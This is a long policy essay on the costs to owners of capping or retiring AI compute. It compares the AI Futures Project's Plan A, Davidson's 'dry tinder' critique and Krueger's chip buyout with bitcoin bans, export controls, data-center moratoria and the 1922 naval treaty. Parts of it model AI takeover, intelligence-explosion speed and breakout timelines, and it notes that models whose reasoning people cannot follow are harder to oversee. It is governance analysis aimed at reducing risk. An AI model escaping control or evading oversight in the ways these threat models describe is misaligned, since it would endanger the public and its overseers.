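Larsen and Dean think a year's delay alone would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to adopt either the MIRI agreement or Plan A, described below. In the meantime, companies could buy as many chips as they like. If the world's stock kept tripling each year, it would grow from about 45 million H100-equivalents in January 2027, when the proposed cap would begin, to 135 million a year later.

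Such a delay makes the next agreement more expensive, because most of those chips would be nearly new. The company could also undo the change quickly, because it would still have the chips, networks and researchers.

### Plan A builds more chips and holds them hostage

Larsen and Dean also worked on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. *AI 2040* calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast.

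The governments would first locate the existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%. Most are in data centers that are too large to hide, and the governments would trace most of the rest through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Manufacturers would then send new chips only to licensed customers.

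The AI 2040 plan allows growth under a cap, with tradable permits. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes governments auctioning permits for new computing and robot capacity. According to Rodriguez and Cox's notes to a podcast about the plan, the proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend because only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37. The money therefore goes from chip owners to the public.

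In the scenario, the American cap for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, more than 300 times the world's total in January 2026, so few owners would have to switch off any chips. Owners would lose the extra growth they might have had without a cap, and the auctions would take part of the profit on the growth that remained.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, puts the United States' share of world compute at 80% before the deal and 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. On his figures, total world compute grows about 10,000-fold over that period, so American holdings would still grow more than 4,000-fold. Whether an American government would count that as a gain or a loss depends on how much it cares about its lead over China.

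Under an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction, the United States and China would enforce an agreement by each giving the other the means to destroy its computing power. In Davidson's description, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running. If China caught the United States cheating, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centers, and the United States could do the same to China.

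Each country keeps a reserve in "cold storage" that its rival doesn't threaten. The reserve matches what the country had before the deal. On Davidson's figures, that would be about 1% of the total in 2033 and 0.01% in 2040. If the deal broke down and both sides carried out the threat, they would lose almost everything they had built under it. The old chips would be safe, but they would earn nothing for their owners if "cold storage" means that they sit unused.

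Private investors would want a high return for financing buildings that a foreign government had the means and the right to bomb. Most of the protected lenders financing Anthropic's Google-designed chips accept 5.75% interest. If they expected a 5% chance of total destruction each year, they would need about 11.3% to earn the same expected return. A government guarantee could lower the rate, but taxpayers would carry the risk.

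Investors would also want to know who decides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, argues that Plan A describes in detail how each side could destroy the other's compute but has no real decision procedures. That is a serious gap if the decision can destroy most of the world's AI hardware.

### Would more chips make a breakdown worse?

Davidson's main objection is that if the threat failed, the deal collapsed and an intelligence explosion began, more chips would let AI systems run more copies and more experiments at once. He compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder piled up inside a city by people trying to control a fire.

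The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute speeds up this process by about five times. Forethought applies that figure to the plan's own growth rates:

| Year the deal breaks down | Compute compared with the start of the deal | Speed of the intelligence explosion | If it would have lasted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | about 100× | about 25× | about two weeks |
| 2040 | about 10,000× | about 600× | less than a day |

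Public research adds to the danger. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A government that broke the deal could immediately use all the forbidden algorithms, and more countries and companies would have enough chips to do the same.

Plan A addresses this problem with a threat of mutual destruction. Davidson writes that he raised the problem while the plan was still a draft, and that the plan makes the threat central for this reason. He doubts the threat would work. If an intelligence explosion takes days, inspectors would have to detect cheating and governments would have to respond within hours. A cheating government would also prepare to defend its data centers and would copy its best software somewhere safe before anyone could destroy the data centers.

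Davidson worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat to destroy a violator's data centers. Suppose the United States broke the deal in 2040. If China destroyed the American data centers, it would expect to lose its own, and its compute would drop from more than half of America's to a tenth, because only the pre-deal reserves would survive. The threat also has to cover chip factories and robots, since a country that kept them could rebuild quickly. Davidson argues that these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy by then.

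Plan A is attractive to chip owners because it lets the stock of chips keep growing. A larger stock also makes the punishment more expensive for the country that has to start it. Davidson points to Nvidia's successful lobbying against American export controls as a small preview of the pressure a president would face. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval, which shows how hard it is to make the threat believable.

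Davidson's alternative is to ban new chips and factories first and let AI improve slowly through software. Governments could add hardware later if that looked safer. Removing hardware later would mean destroying data centers and factories that people had already paid for, and he expects great reluctance to do that. A freeze would cost suppliers a lot and dash chip owners' hopes of expanding, but existing chips would become scarcer and probably more valuable.

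He isn't certain about this. Software advances leak to secret projects much more easily than chips do. Developers with plenty of compute could also use large models whose reasoning people can read. A shortage would push them toward smaller models that reason in ways people can't follow.

One reviewer of Plan A reasonably replies that the danger depends less on speed than on how well researchers know how to control AI when the explosion starts, and that the deal would give them years to learn. Governments and AI systems might also choose not to go as fast as the hardware allows. Davidson accepts that speed matters little to someone who already thinks disaster is almost certain. It matters far more to someone who puts the risk at around 10% and thinks a shortage of chips would otherwise prevent an explosion, since on that view Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avoid.

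The AI Futures Project hasn't ruled out a smaller stock of chips. In the discussion after the launch, one commenter proposed a version of the plan that restricts the chip supply but lets algorithms improve, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years. Another argued that less compute in the world is better. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that Plan S, the scenario's near-total halt to AI development, "might even be better than Plan A".

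### Buying the chips and destroying them

In April 2026, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger called on governments to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. The supply chain depends on a few companies, such as TSMC, ASML and the German firm Zeiss, which makes the lenses for ASML's machines. Governments could shut these companies down much more easily than they could watch every computer in the world. Krueger mainly wants to avoid that surveillance. He expects governments to spy on everyone or go to war over data centers if powerful chips become common and dangerous AI gets cheaper to build.

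He also proposes that governments cover the losses by buying out the companies involved and buying unaccounted-for chips from anyone who hands them in, perhaps at well above the market price.

Krueger doesn't estimate the cost of a buyout. At the 2025 price in the MIRI draft, about $31,000 per H100, buying the world's January 2026 stock would have cost around $470 billion, with about $330 billion going to the five largest American owners. Used chips should cost less than new ones, but the stock has grown a lot since January. The figure also excludes buildings, power contracts, chip factories and the profits investors expect from AI, so a full buyout would cost far more.

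Buying up hidden chips would be much cheaper. If the AI Futures Project is right that governments could track down all but 1.5% of existing chips, about 225,000 H100-equivalents of the January stock would be missing. Buying them would cost $7 billion at the 2025 price and $21 billion at triple that. That would be worth paying, because if somebody managed to gather those chips in one place and run them at half their peak 8-bit speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 75 minutes. But a high price for undeclared chips gives owners a reason not to declare them, so the government would have to count the declared chips first or announce the price only after the registration deadline.

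One reader of Krueger's proposal asked whether he wanted to close TSMC entirely, since its factories also make chips for phones and laptops. They may not have to close, because inspectors can easily tell AI chips from other chips by features such as their large amounts of fast memory, as Scher and colleagues note. But a factory that kept making phone chips would also keep much of the equipment and skill needed to make AI chips again.

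A commenter on *AI 2040* suggested a slower version. Governments would stop production of the machines that print advanced circuits, then retire existing machines over several years or pay companies to do so. AI chips would gradually wear out, and governments would speed this up by buying chips back and either destroying them or moving them to other work, such as scientific simulations. The commenter expected this to return computing to roughly its 2005 level and admitted it would be politically harder than stopping AI alone, because it would affect all computers.

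Waiting for chips to wear out raises the price of a buyback, because the remaining chips become scarcer and more valuable. Owners who expect this will hold on to theirs. A government would do better to fix its price at the start, or to restrict the use of the chips before buying them, though owners would say that the restriction had caused their loss.

Moving chips to scientific work would save some of their value. But many simulations need high-precision arithmetic, and some of the newest AI chips are slow at it because their designers prioritized the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Inspectors would still have to monitor the chips, since the new operators could switch them back to AI.

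### The price of a longer warning

The proposals trade the owners' losses against the time other states would have to react if someone broke the agreement.

| Proposal | Existing chips | Money | What a state could use if it broke the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Keep running existing models in monitored sites | No payment to owners in the first twelve articles | All its declared chips, until others disable them |
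| Larsen and Dean | Keep running, with less capabilities research | No payment, but more capacity to sell | All its chips, including those bought during the delay |
| AI Futures Project | Keep running or go into reserve while the stock grows | Owners buy permits to expand | A much larger stock, unless a rival destroys it |
| Krueger | Governments retire them | Buyouts and buybacks | Hidden chips and whatever it can rebuild |

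The warning before a breakout could be short. At half its peak 8-bit speed, SpaceX's Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 minutes and 10²⁶ in a little over a day. A real breakout would take longer, because training doesn't spread that efficiently over a million chips and a developer needs many experiments before a successful run. It would still probably take weeks or months, compared with the decade or more that Scher and colleagues expect if the chips and factories were gone.

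Some measures fall between these extremes. Slow network cables would let chips serve customers but make it hard to train large models, and an owner who wanted to train would have to rewire the site in front of the inspectors. Remote switches could disable chips without destroying them. Both measures would cost owners much less than retiring the chips, but they would protect other states only until someone got around them. Nobody has measured how long that would take a determined government.

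If a government removes chips to get a longer warning and doesn't pay for them, the owners bear the full loss. A buyout would spread the cost over all taxpayers. The January 2026 stock is estimated at $470 billion, about seven months of the capital spending that analysts projected for the five largest American firms that year. A buyout would cost more after another few years of growth, and by then many more companies, lenders and workers would depend on the chips.

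## Compute that governments have already devalued without paying

Since 2021, governments have several times reduced or wiped out the value of computing hardware without compensating the owners, though none has yet made anyone switch off AI chips under a compute cap. The owners' losses depended mostly on whether another country or another kind of customer would still take the machines.

### China closes its bitcoin mines

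Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, relies on computers around the world instead of a bank to keep its records. In a process called mining, these computers compete to solve a puzzle by guessing numbers, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions and receives new coins. On average, a miner who makes 1% of the world's guesses gets 1% of the new coins. Serious miners use chips that can only make these guesses.

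China had about three quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining power in 2019. In May 2021, a committee of its cabinet announced a crackdown, citing financial risks, and over the following weeks the provinces where most miners worked ordered them to shut down. The government didn't buy the machines or pay for lost business.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research center at the University of Cambridge, maps mining by country using data from mining pools, groups of miners who share their winnings. Its map showed China with 46% of mining in April 2021. The other figures below for April and August come from Blockworks' *China's Global Bitcoin Hash Power Slips to 0%, Here's Why*, and those for January come from the Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

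| Share of world mining power | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% |

That October, *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) announced that the United States had taken the lead. But a country's share can rise without any machines moving there. If all the Chinese machines had stopped and nothing else had changed, the smaller total alone would have raised the American share from 16.8% to 31% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 15%. That accounts for most of the rise in both countries' shares by August.

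China's reported share of zero is also hard to believe. Miners can hide their location by connecting through foreign servers, and five months later the map showed China back at 21% of the network's computing power, which the Cambridge center links to covert mining. The network's total power had reached a new record by then, so if the map is right, Chinese mining had regained nearly half of its April level or more, despite a complete ban and a strong police force. Owners had no reason to hand in their machines, since nobody was offering to pay for them.

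Owners who obeyed could sell their machines, store them or ship them abroad. June was a bad time to sell because Bitcoin had lost roughly half its value since April and many other miners were selling the same models. Bitmain, the largest manufacturer, suspended its own spot sales to relieve the pressure on prices. Shipping was cheap by comparison. CNBC reported that a company in Guangzhou was flying machines to Maryland for less than $10 a kilogram, or under $150 for a typical machine.

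Owners lost much more from leaving machines idle than they paid for freight. In early July 2021, the network paid out about 900 coins a day, worth around $30 million. An Antminer S19 Pro, one of the best machines available, made slightly more than one per million of the world's guesses. It would have earned about $35 a day and used $4 of electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner who kept one in a warehouse for three months therefore lost about $2,800, a large part of the machine's resale price.

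Many machines sat idle because sites with cheap power were scarce. Kazakhstan was close and had cheap electricity, but the arriving miners strained its grid. The authorities began rationing power to miners that autumn and cut them off in January 2022. Miners who found space in the United States did far better, since bitcoin reached a new record in November. No reliable total exists for Chinese owners' losses, and a total would hide the difference between owners who sold in June and those whose machines were running in Texas by November.

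Foreign miners gained part of what Chinese owners lost in the ban, without doing anything. The network pays out the same number of coins however many machines take part, so if 46% of them stop and the price of bitcoin doesn't change, each remaining machine earns 85% more.

### If every country had closed its mines at once

A ban in every country in the same month would have left legal owners with scrap metal, because their chips can't run any other program and there would have been nowhere to ship them.

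Cheating would also have been very profitable. If governments had shut down 90% of the world's mining power, each surviving machine would have earned ten times as many coins once the network had adjusted the difficulty of its puzzle. The price of bitcoin might have collapsed, which would have reduced the temptation, but nobody can say how far. A worldwide stock cap on AI chips would create a similar problem, because scarcity raises the rent that a hidden cluster can earn, and the incentive to hide one would be strongest when inspectors had found nearly all the others.

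AI chips can do many kinds of work, so an agreement that left some of it legal would preserve some of their value even if every country joined.

China's decision also counts against the idea that a state with most of the hardware will always protect it. In 2019, China's share of mining was about as large as the share of AI compute that the five biggest American owners hold now. Its leaders still closed the industry, because they saw mining as a financial risk and a waste of electricity, and because the miners had little influence over them. American leaders see AI chips as a source of national power, and Nvidia and the cloud companies have a lot of influence, so China's decision is weak evidence of how the United States would act. It does show that a government doesn't always care about its own firms' losses.

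### Ethereum idles graphics chips worldwide

Miners of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, did face something close to a worldwide shutdown, though no government was involved. On September 15, 2022, Ethereum's developers replaced mining with a system in which people who lock up coins as a deposit confirm the transactions. Income from mining Ethereum stopped everywhere that day, so miners couldn't preserve it by moving abroad.

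Most Ethereum miners used graphics cards, the same kind that gamers buy. Just before the switch, the network was making nearly 900 trillion guesses a second, and a typical card made 60 to 100 million. That implies 9 to 15 million cards, or somewhat fewer because some miners used specialized machines.

Some miners switched their cards to smaller currencies. The computing power behind Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of the original network, multiplied within a day. But its coins were worth only a few percent as much as Ethereum's, so the same small income was now split among far more cards, and many of the newcomers soon left. Many cards were sold second-hand to gamers, in a market where prices had been falling for months.

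The miners had known for years that the switch was coming, although the developers repeatedly postponed it. Careful owners stopped buying cards, ran the ones they had for as long as possible and sold some early. A falling cap with a published schedule would give chip owners the same chance to prepare. It would also push down resale prices before the cap took effect, since every owner would see the same schedule.

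A few miners turned to renting out computing power. CoreWeave, the cloud company that now supplies OpenAI, started as an Ethereum miner. Its old cards were of limited use for AI, because large models need far more memory and faster connections than gaming hardware provides, so it built its AI business on newly bought data-center chips. It mainly carried over its knowledge of how to buy, power and cool thousands of chips. Some bitcoin miners later reused their sites. Core Scientific, for example, converted several of its mines to house CoreWeave's AI hardware. The power connections turned out to be worth more than the mining machines, but only because the AI industry wanted them, and that industry would itself be shrinking under a worldwide stock cap on AI chips.

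### Nvidia's unsold chips for China

Export controls reduce a chip's value by taking away its customers. After the United States barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China in 2022, the company designed weaker ones that stayed within the limits, including the H20. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 as well, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves.

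The actual charge was $4.5 billion. In its results for the quarter that ended on April 27, Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the new rule and had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. Adding the charge to the $2.5 billion would overstate the loss, because the charge covers what Nvidia had spent or promised to spend on chips and parts, while the $2.5 billion is what customers would have paid, partly for the same chips. A company compensated for both would be paid twice for some of its chips.

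Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in May that the company's H20 inventory "cannot be sold or repurposed", Fortune (2025) reported. According to the article, Nvidia didn't explain why it had written the chips down to zero instead of selling them to other customers. But in the next quarter, it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge.

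Compensation based on a company's write-downs can be too high, because companies write assets down early and cautiously to avoid breaking accounting rules against overstating what they own. If a government had paid Nvidia $4.5 billion in May, it would have been clear by August that it had overpaid. A government would do better to pay in stages, or to take the chips in exchange for the money.

The rule applied only to new exports, so Chinese companies kept the H20s they had already received. Those chips probably became more valuable, because replacements had become hard to get. The loss fell on Nvidia, the American manufacturer, rather than on the chips' Chinese owners.

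Nvidia could afford the charge, which was about a tenth of its revenue that quarter. Revenue still grew by 69% from a year earlier. A smaller chip designer that relied on China for most of its sales might not have survived.

In August 2025, the American government agreed to license Nvidia's H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and it made the same arrangement with AMD. On sales of $4.6 billion, the government's share would be $690 million. So Nvidia received no compensation for losing the market and then had to pay to get part of it back. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, in return for 25%.

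Nvidia's sales in China did not recover immediately after the licenses were granted. In its results that August, sales to customers billed in China were $2.8 billion, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025). Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, partly to help domestic chipmakers. Selling the chips required both an American license and Beijing's acceptance, so either country could strand them on its own.

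The same results show that sales records can be a poor guide to where chips are. Revenue billed to Singapore rose 80% to $10.1 billion, but Nvidia said that these products almost always go elsewhere. American customers accounted for 99% of the Singapore revenue from the controlled data-center chips. A fund that allocated payments by billing address would pay Singapore far more than it had lost.

Huang has long argued that the controls help Chinese manufacturers and shut American ones out. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but foreign bitcoin miners benefited in the same way in 2021. When one country acts alone, competitors elsewhere gain part of what its owners lose. An agreement that both the United States and China joined would remove much of that complaint, though it would also eliminate the customers these manufacturers compete for.

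### Two AI models withdrawn for 19 days

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system, although the president's executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

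The loss is hard to estimate from outside because it depends on how much the two models were earning. Nineteen days is 5.2% of a year, so for every $10 billion of yearly revenue from the models, Anthropic could have lost at most about $520 million in direct sales. The actual loss would be lower if customers accepted one of the company's older models in the meantime, and higher if some of them left for a competitor and stayed.

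American export-control law has no procedure for paying a company that loses sales this way. The government can therefore impose such an order at almost no cost to its budget, which may be one reason it acted within days.

The chips that had served the two models could run others, so the order stranded little or no hardware. In that respect it resembled a training-run cap, but a very mild one because investors could treat a 19-day interruption as a delay.

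### States stop new data centers

Several American states have restricted data centers, mostly out of concern about electricity bills, water and pollution. The rules aren't aimed at dangerous AI, but they limit where new compute can go and are a test of how owners and local politicians react to restrictions.

Maine came close to being the first state to ban large new data centers. Its legislature passed LD 307, which would have banned new data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026. According to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she supported a moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data center on the site of a former paper mill in Jay. The mill had provided about 22% of the town's tax base when it closed in 2023. Mills expected the data center to create more than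 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, or up to $5.5 million of investment per permanent job.

The bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, disputed the governor's account. *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto* (Budion, 2026) reports that she told the House some of the project's permits were for an earlier, different project and others had not been issued. She also said that town officials had learned of the data center only after she introduced her bill. Emails obtained by the Bangor Daily News suggest that the developer prompted some of the local support. *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* (O'Connor, 2026) reported in July that the developer had asked for letters from local people to give Mills "cover" for a veto.

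On April 29, the House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, 20 votes short of the required two-thirds, so the moratorium failed. Kail reports in *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills' veto of data center ban* that the Senate upheld the veto by 20 to 11. Mills signed an executive order creating a council to study data centers, and a separate law now excludes them from the state's business tax incentives.

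Nobody had built the Jay project, so its backers had much less to lose than the owner of a running data center. They still stopped a statewide moratorium because they had the support of Mills, a veto player whose signature it needed. Mills said she would have signed it with a single exemption, so the legislature could probably have had its moratorium by granting one. An international agreement could face the same choice with every member, and a cap with dozens of exceptions would soon stop limiting compute.

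New York followed on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing discretionary permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more until the state finishes an environmental review. She expected the review to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). The more than 130 data centers already operating in the state can continue. A new project can also go ahead if the agency declared its application complete before July 14, or if it needs only local permits.

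The pause covers expansions as well as new sites, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026). It exempts data centers used mainly for medical care or certain kinds of research, including those of Empire AI, a state-backed academic consortium.

Completed paperwork is a simple test for exemption, but a developer who had bought land and ordered transformers could fail it while one who had only filed earlier passed. The cutoff date also has to come as a surprise. If a government announced months ahead that complete applications would be safe, every developer would rush to complete one. Buyers would likewise rush to order chips before a stock cap that exempted existing chips.

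The order affected about $10 billion of planned projects, much of it at an early stage, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Yet developers had asked the state's grid operator to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the buildings and power infrastructure for those would cost about $156 billion, and the computing equipment $336 billion. Those totals are consistent with the $10 billion figure only if most of the requests were speculative. Developers often apply in several places for a data center they will build only once, so a state that compensated every blocked request would mostly be paying for data centers that nobody was going to build.

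Alongside the pause, New York's state development agency proposed that developers themselves pay the host community about $1 million for each megawatt of power demand. A 200-megawatt campus would owe $200 million, a little over 2% of Van Nieuwerburgh's total cost of $8.2 billion. The state evidently believes that permission to build is now valuable enough to charge for.

New York's legislature had passed its own, stricter version in June. The bill would impose a one-year halt on environmental permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but it exempts projects already under construction and lets existing sites renew or modify their permits (Greenberg Traurig, *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium Bill, Awaits Governor's Approval*). It had still not reached Hochul's desk in early December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't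 Go Far*).

Oregon followed in September, when Governor Tina Kotek froze requests to use state land for data centers until July 2027, exempting those that agencies had already approved (Porter, 2026, *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027*). In October she extended the pause to new air and water permits. *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (The Corvallis Advocate, 2026) explains that this stops most new data centers and expansions in practice. The industry objected, but data centers that already had their permits could keep running.

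In the November 2026 elections, new governors won in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas after promising to stop or pause data center construction. These states, together with New York and Oregon, whose governors pledged to extend their pauses, have about 40% of the country's planned data center capacity (Stock and Thornton, 2026, *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting*). Voters also approved, or were on track to approve, 46 local measures that hold up development. Eight of the towns that adopted bans were in Maine, and one of them, North Berwick, made its ban permanent (O'Connor, 2026, *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*).

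In state after state, American voters chose candidates who want to build fewer data centers, which suggests that a compute-rich country may not fight for every one. These voters don't own the hardware, and many expect it to raise their electricity bills. But voting for these candidates isn't the same as supporting a treaty with China, and a national government may well see things differently from a town in Maine.

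On the Thursday after the vote, the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% and American shares lost $2.3 trillion, which Stock and Thornton attribute to expectations of tighter regulation. The loss was about six times the $360–410 billion of equipment that the stock cap in the earlier example would strand, and it happened before any of the new governors had taken office. But *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), a Reuters report, also mentions worries about the financing of AI and the returns on it, so the election can't explain the whole fall.

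Owners of existing data centers might gain from moratoria. Weiss Ratings' *The Data Center Freeze That's Boosting REITs* argues that each new moratorium makes finished data centers scarcer, and expects two large landlords, Equinix and Digital Realty, to benefit. The source is an investment newsletter that recommends shares, so it may be biased, but the basic economics is sound. Suppose American capacity would otherwise have doubled, and moratoria block 40% of the growth. If none of the blocked capacity moves elsewhere and demand has an elasticity of 1, rents end up 25% higher than they would have been. If half of the blocked projects move to another state or country, the increase is only 11%.

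The landlords would also lose, because a pause on expansions limits their growth. But they can still swap old chips for faster ones in the same building, on the same power supply, which would seldom require a new environmental permit. Compute in these states can therefore keep rising under a moratorium, and the buildings that house it become more valuable. A falling cap would eventually restrict the compute in those buildings too.

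## Weapons given up by rival powers: warships scrapped in 1922 and uranium bought from 1993

China could close its bitcoin mines and Washington could cut off Nvidia's exports without any other country's consent, but a compute cap would need rivals to agree. Rival powers have agreed to give up expensive military assets before. In 1922, the leading naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of warships without paying one another. From 1993, the United States bought uranium from Russian nuclear weapons, and Russia stopped shipments more than once when payment was in doubt.

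### The fleet the United States offered to scrap

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan competed to build capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armored battlecruisers. The United States had the largest program under way. On November 12, 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to give up almost all of it.

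His speech, published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), listed 15 unfinished capital ships on which the United States had already spent more than $330 million. Some were over 80% complete. Hughes also told the British and Japanese delegates which of their own ships he wanted them to scrap:

| | New ships given up | Tonnage when finished | Older ships scrapped | Tonnage |
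|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 227,740 |
| Britain | 4 | 172,000 | 19 | 411,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,100 | 10 | 159,828 |

Britain had spent money on its four new ships but hadn't started building them. Two of Japan's seven were still only piles of material, and Japan would also drop eight more planned ships. The Spectator (1921) counted 30 ships and 845,740 tons in the American offer.

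The older ships were easy to give up. Most of the finished American ships on the final list were 13 to 20 years old. Britain scrapped twenty capital ships, and the head of its navy later told Parliament that none had been in full commission during the talks (Hansard, 1926). Each one in reserve cost about £100,000 a year to maintain. The older ships were like the old chips that a company would switch off first under a stock cap. The 15 unfinished American ships, however, were among the most modern in the world.

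### Why the biggest builder made the offer

Hughes admitted that stopping would mean a heavy loss, but told the delegates that "the effort to escape sacrifices is futile." The money already spent was gone either way, and the United States would have had to spend much more to finish the ships. It eventually scrapped 11 of the 15. According to a November 1924 news report held by the National Library of New Zealand, the Navy Department had spent $154 million of the $462 million needed to build those 11. Stopping saved the other $308 million, plus the cost of crews and fuel. The department expected to pay about $25 million to destroy the ships it was giving up and settle the cancelled contracts, so the net saving was around $283 million.

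But the country lost any value the ships would have had as weapons, which depended on what its rivals did. Hughes argued that if construction went ahead, other countries would build ships to match, and the race would continue for as long as anyone could afford it. In that case, the extra $308 million would have bought very little security. An AI chip is different because its owner can rent it to customers even if rivals own just as many.

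Congress might also have refused to pay for the ships. In May 1921, the Senate voted 74 to 0 for a proposal by Senator William Borah that the president invite Britain and Japan to talks on cutting naval construction. Within a week of Hughes's speech, Britain had stopped work on its four new battlecruisers, and the Senate was considering a motion to halt American construction too, according to Papers Past's *Disarmament*. If Congress was going to cut the program anyway, Hughes did well to trade the ships while he could still get something for them.

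Japan had its own reasons to agree, since it was spending close to a third of its national budget on the navy and couldn't hope to outbuild the United States. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw a benefit in mutual cuts, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

Britain may have ordered its four battlecruisers mainly to have something to give up. The government placed the orders in October 1921, according to Hansard (1923), only weeks before the conference. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, historians clearly agree that the ships were bargaining counters and that the Treasury never intended to fund them. A state that expected to negotiate over chips would have the same reason to place large orders beforehand.

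Some of the $330 million also helped to buy the United States a larger quota, even though most of the American ships never sailed. Hughes wanted the limits to reflect each navy's existing strength, and he counted the work already done on unfinished ships as part of that strength. This grandfathering helped the United States to claim a fleet as large as Britain's. The final treaty, reproduced in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000.

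### The price of keeping one battleship

Hughes's list of ships to scrap included the *Mutsu*, a new Japanese battleship that he described as launched but unfinished. Japanese newspapers replied that the navy had already commissioned the ship, according to a November 1921 press cable held by the National Library of New Zealand. Japan refused to give it up.

The negotiators let Japan keep the *Mutsu* and scrap an older battleship instead. To restore the balance, the United States completed two of its 15 unfinished ships, the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia*, and scrapped two older ones. Britain had no comparable modern ships to complete, so the treaty let it build two from scratch, even though the treaty was supposed to stop battleship construction. Britain ordered the two ships in December 1922 and was to retire four older ones when they were ready.

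This one exception raised the limits for all three countries 5% above what Hughes had proposed. That was a small concession to make for an agreement, at least compared with Maine, where the legislature refused a single exemption for the Jay data center and lost its whole moratorium.

The powers also made concessions that did not involve ships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Britain and Japan gave up an alliance that had worried the Americans in return for a face-saving four-power pact. The United States promised not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam, which made it less risky for Japan to accept a smaller fleet. These were side payments in the broad sense, but no government sent money to another.

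### Carriers, scrap metal and cancelled contracts

The treaty let each country convert two of the hulls it was due to scrap into aircraft carriers. These could displace up to 33,000 tons, although the normal limit for a carrier was 27,000, according to a U.S. Navy history. The United States chose two battlecruisers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Japan also converted two ships from its scrap list.

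Conversion saved relatively little money. The two American ships were about a third complete when work stopped in February 1922, according to a Senate committee report, *Increase in Limit of Cost of Naval Vessels* (Hale, 1927). Congress had set a limit of $23 million for each, so the work saved was probably worth around $15 million for the pair. Congress raised the limit to $34 million per ship in 1925, and the 1927 report proposed $40 million, which put the whole project at around $80 million. The Navy also got two large carriers, which it badly wanted because its only other one was a small, slow ship converted from a coal carrier.

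The shipbuilders did better, since each kept a fixed fee of $2 million on top of its costs, the same terms that had applied to the battlecruisers since late 1920. The yards had little other work after the treaty, so they charged a growing share of their overhead to these two ships. According to Hale's report, this was the main reason for the last increase. The Navy had tried to negotiate a fixed price, but the half-built hulls were already in the two builders' yards, so no competitor could bid for them.

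The materials from the other 11 unfinished ships sold for $616,000, or 0.4% of what the Navy had spent on them. According to Papers Past's *Scrapped Warships*, the Navy refused foreign bids and made buyers dismantle the ships in America so that no other navy could use them. These conditions must have lowered the price a little, but a battleship only a third built would not have sold for much anyway.

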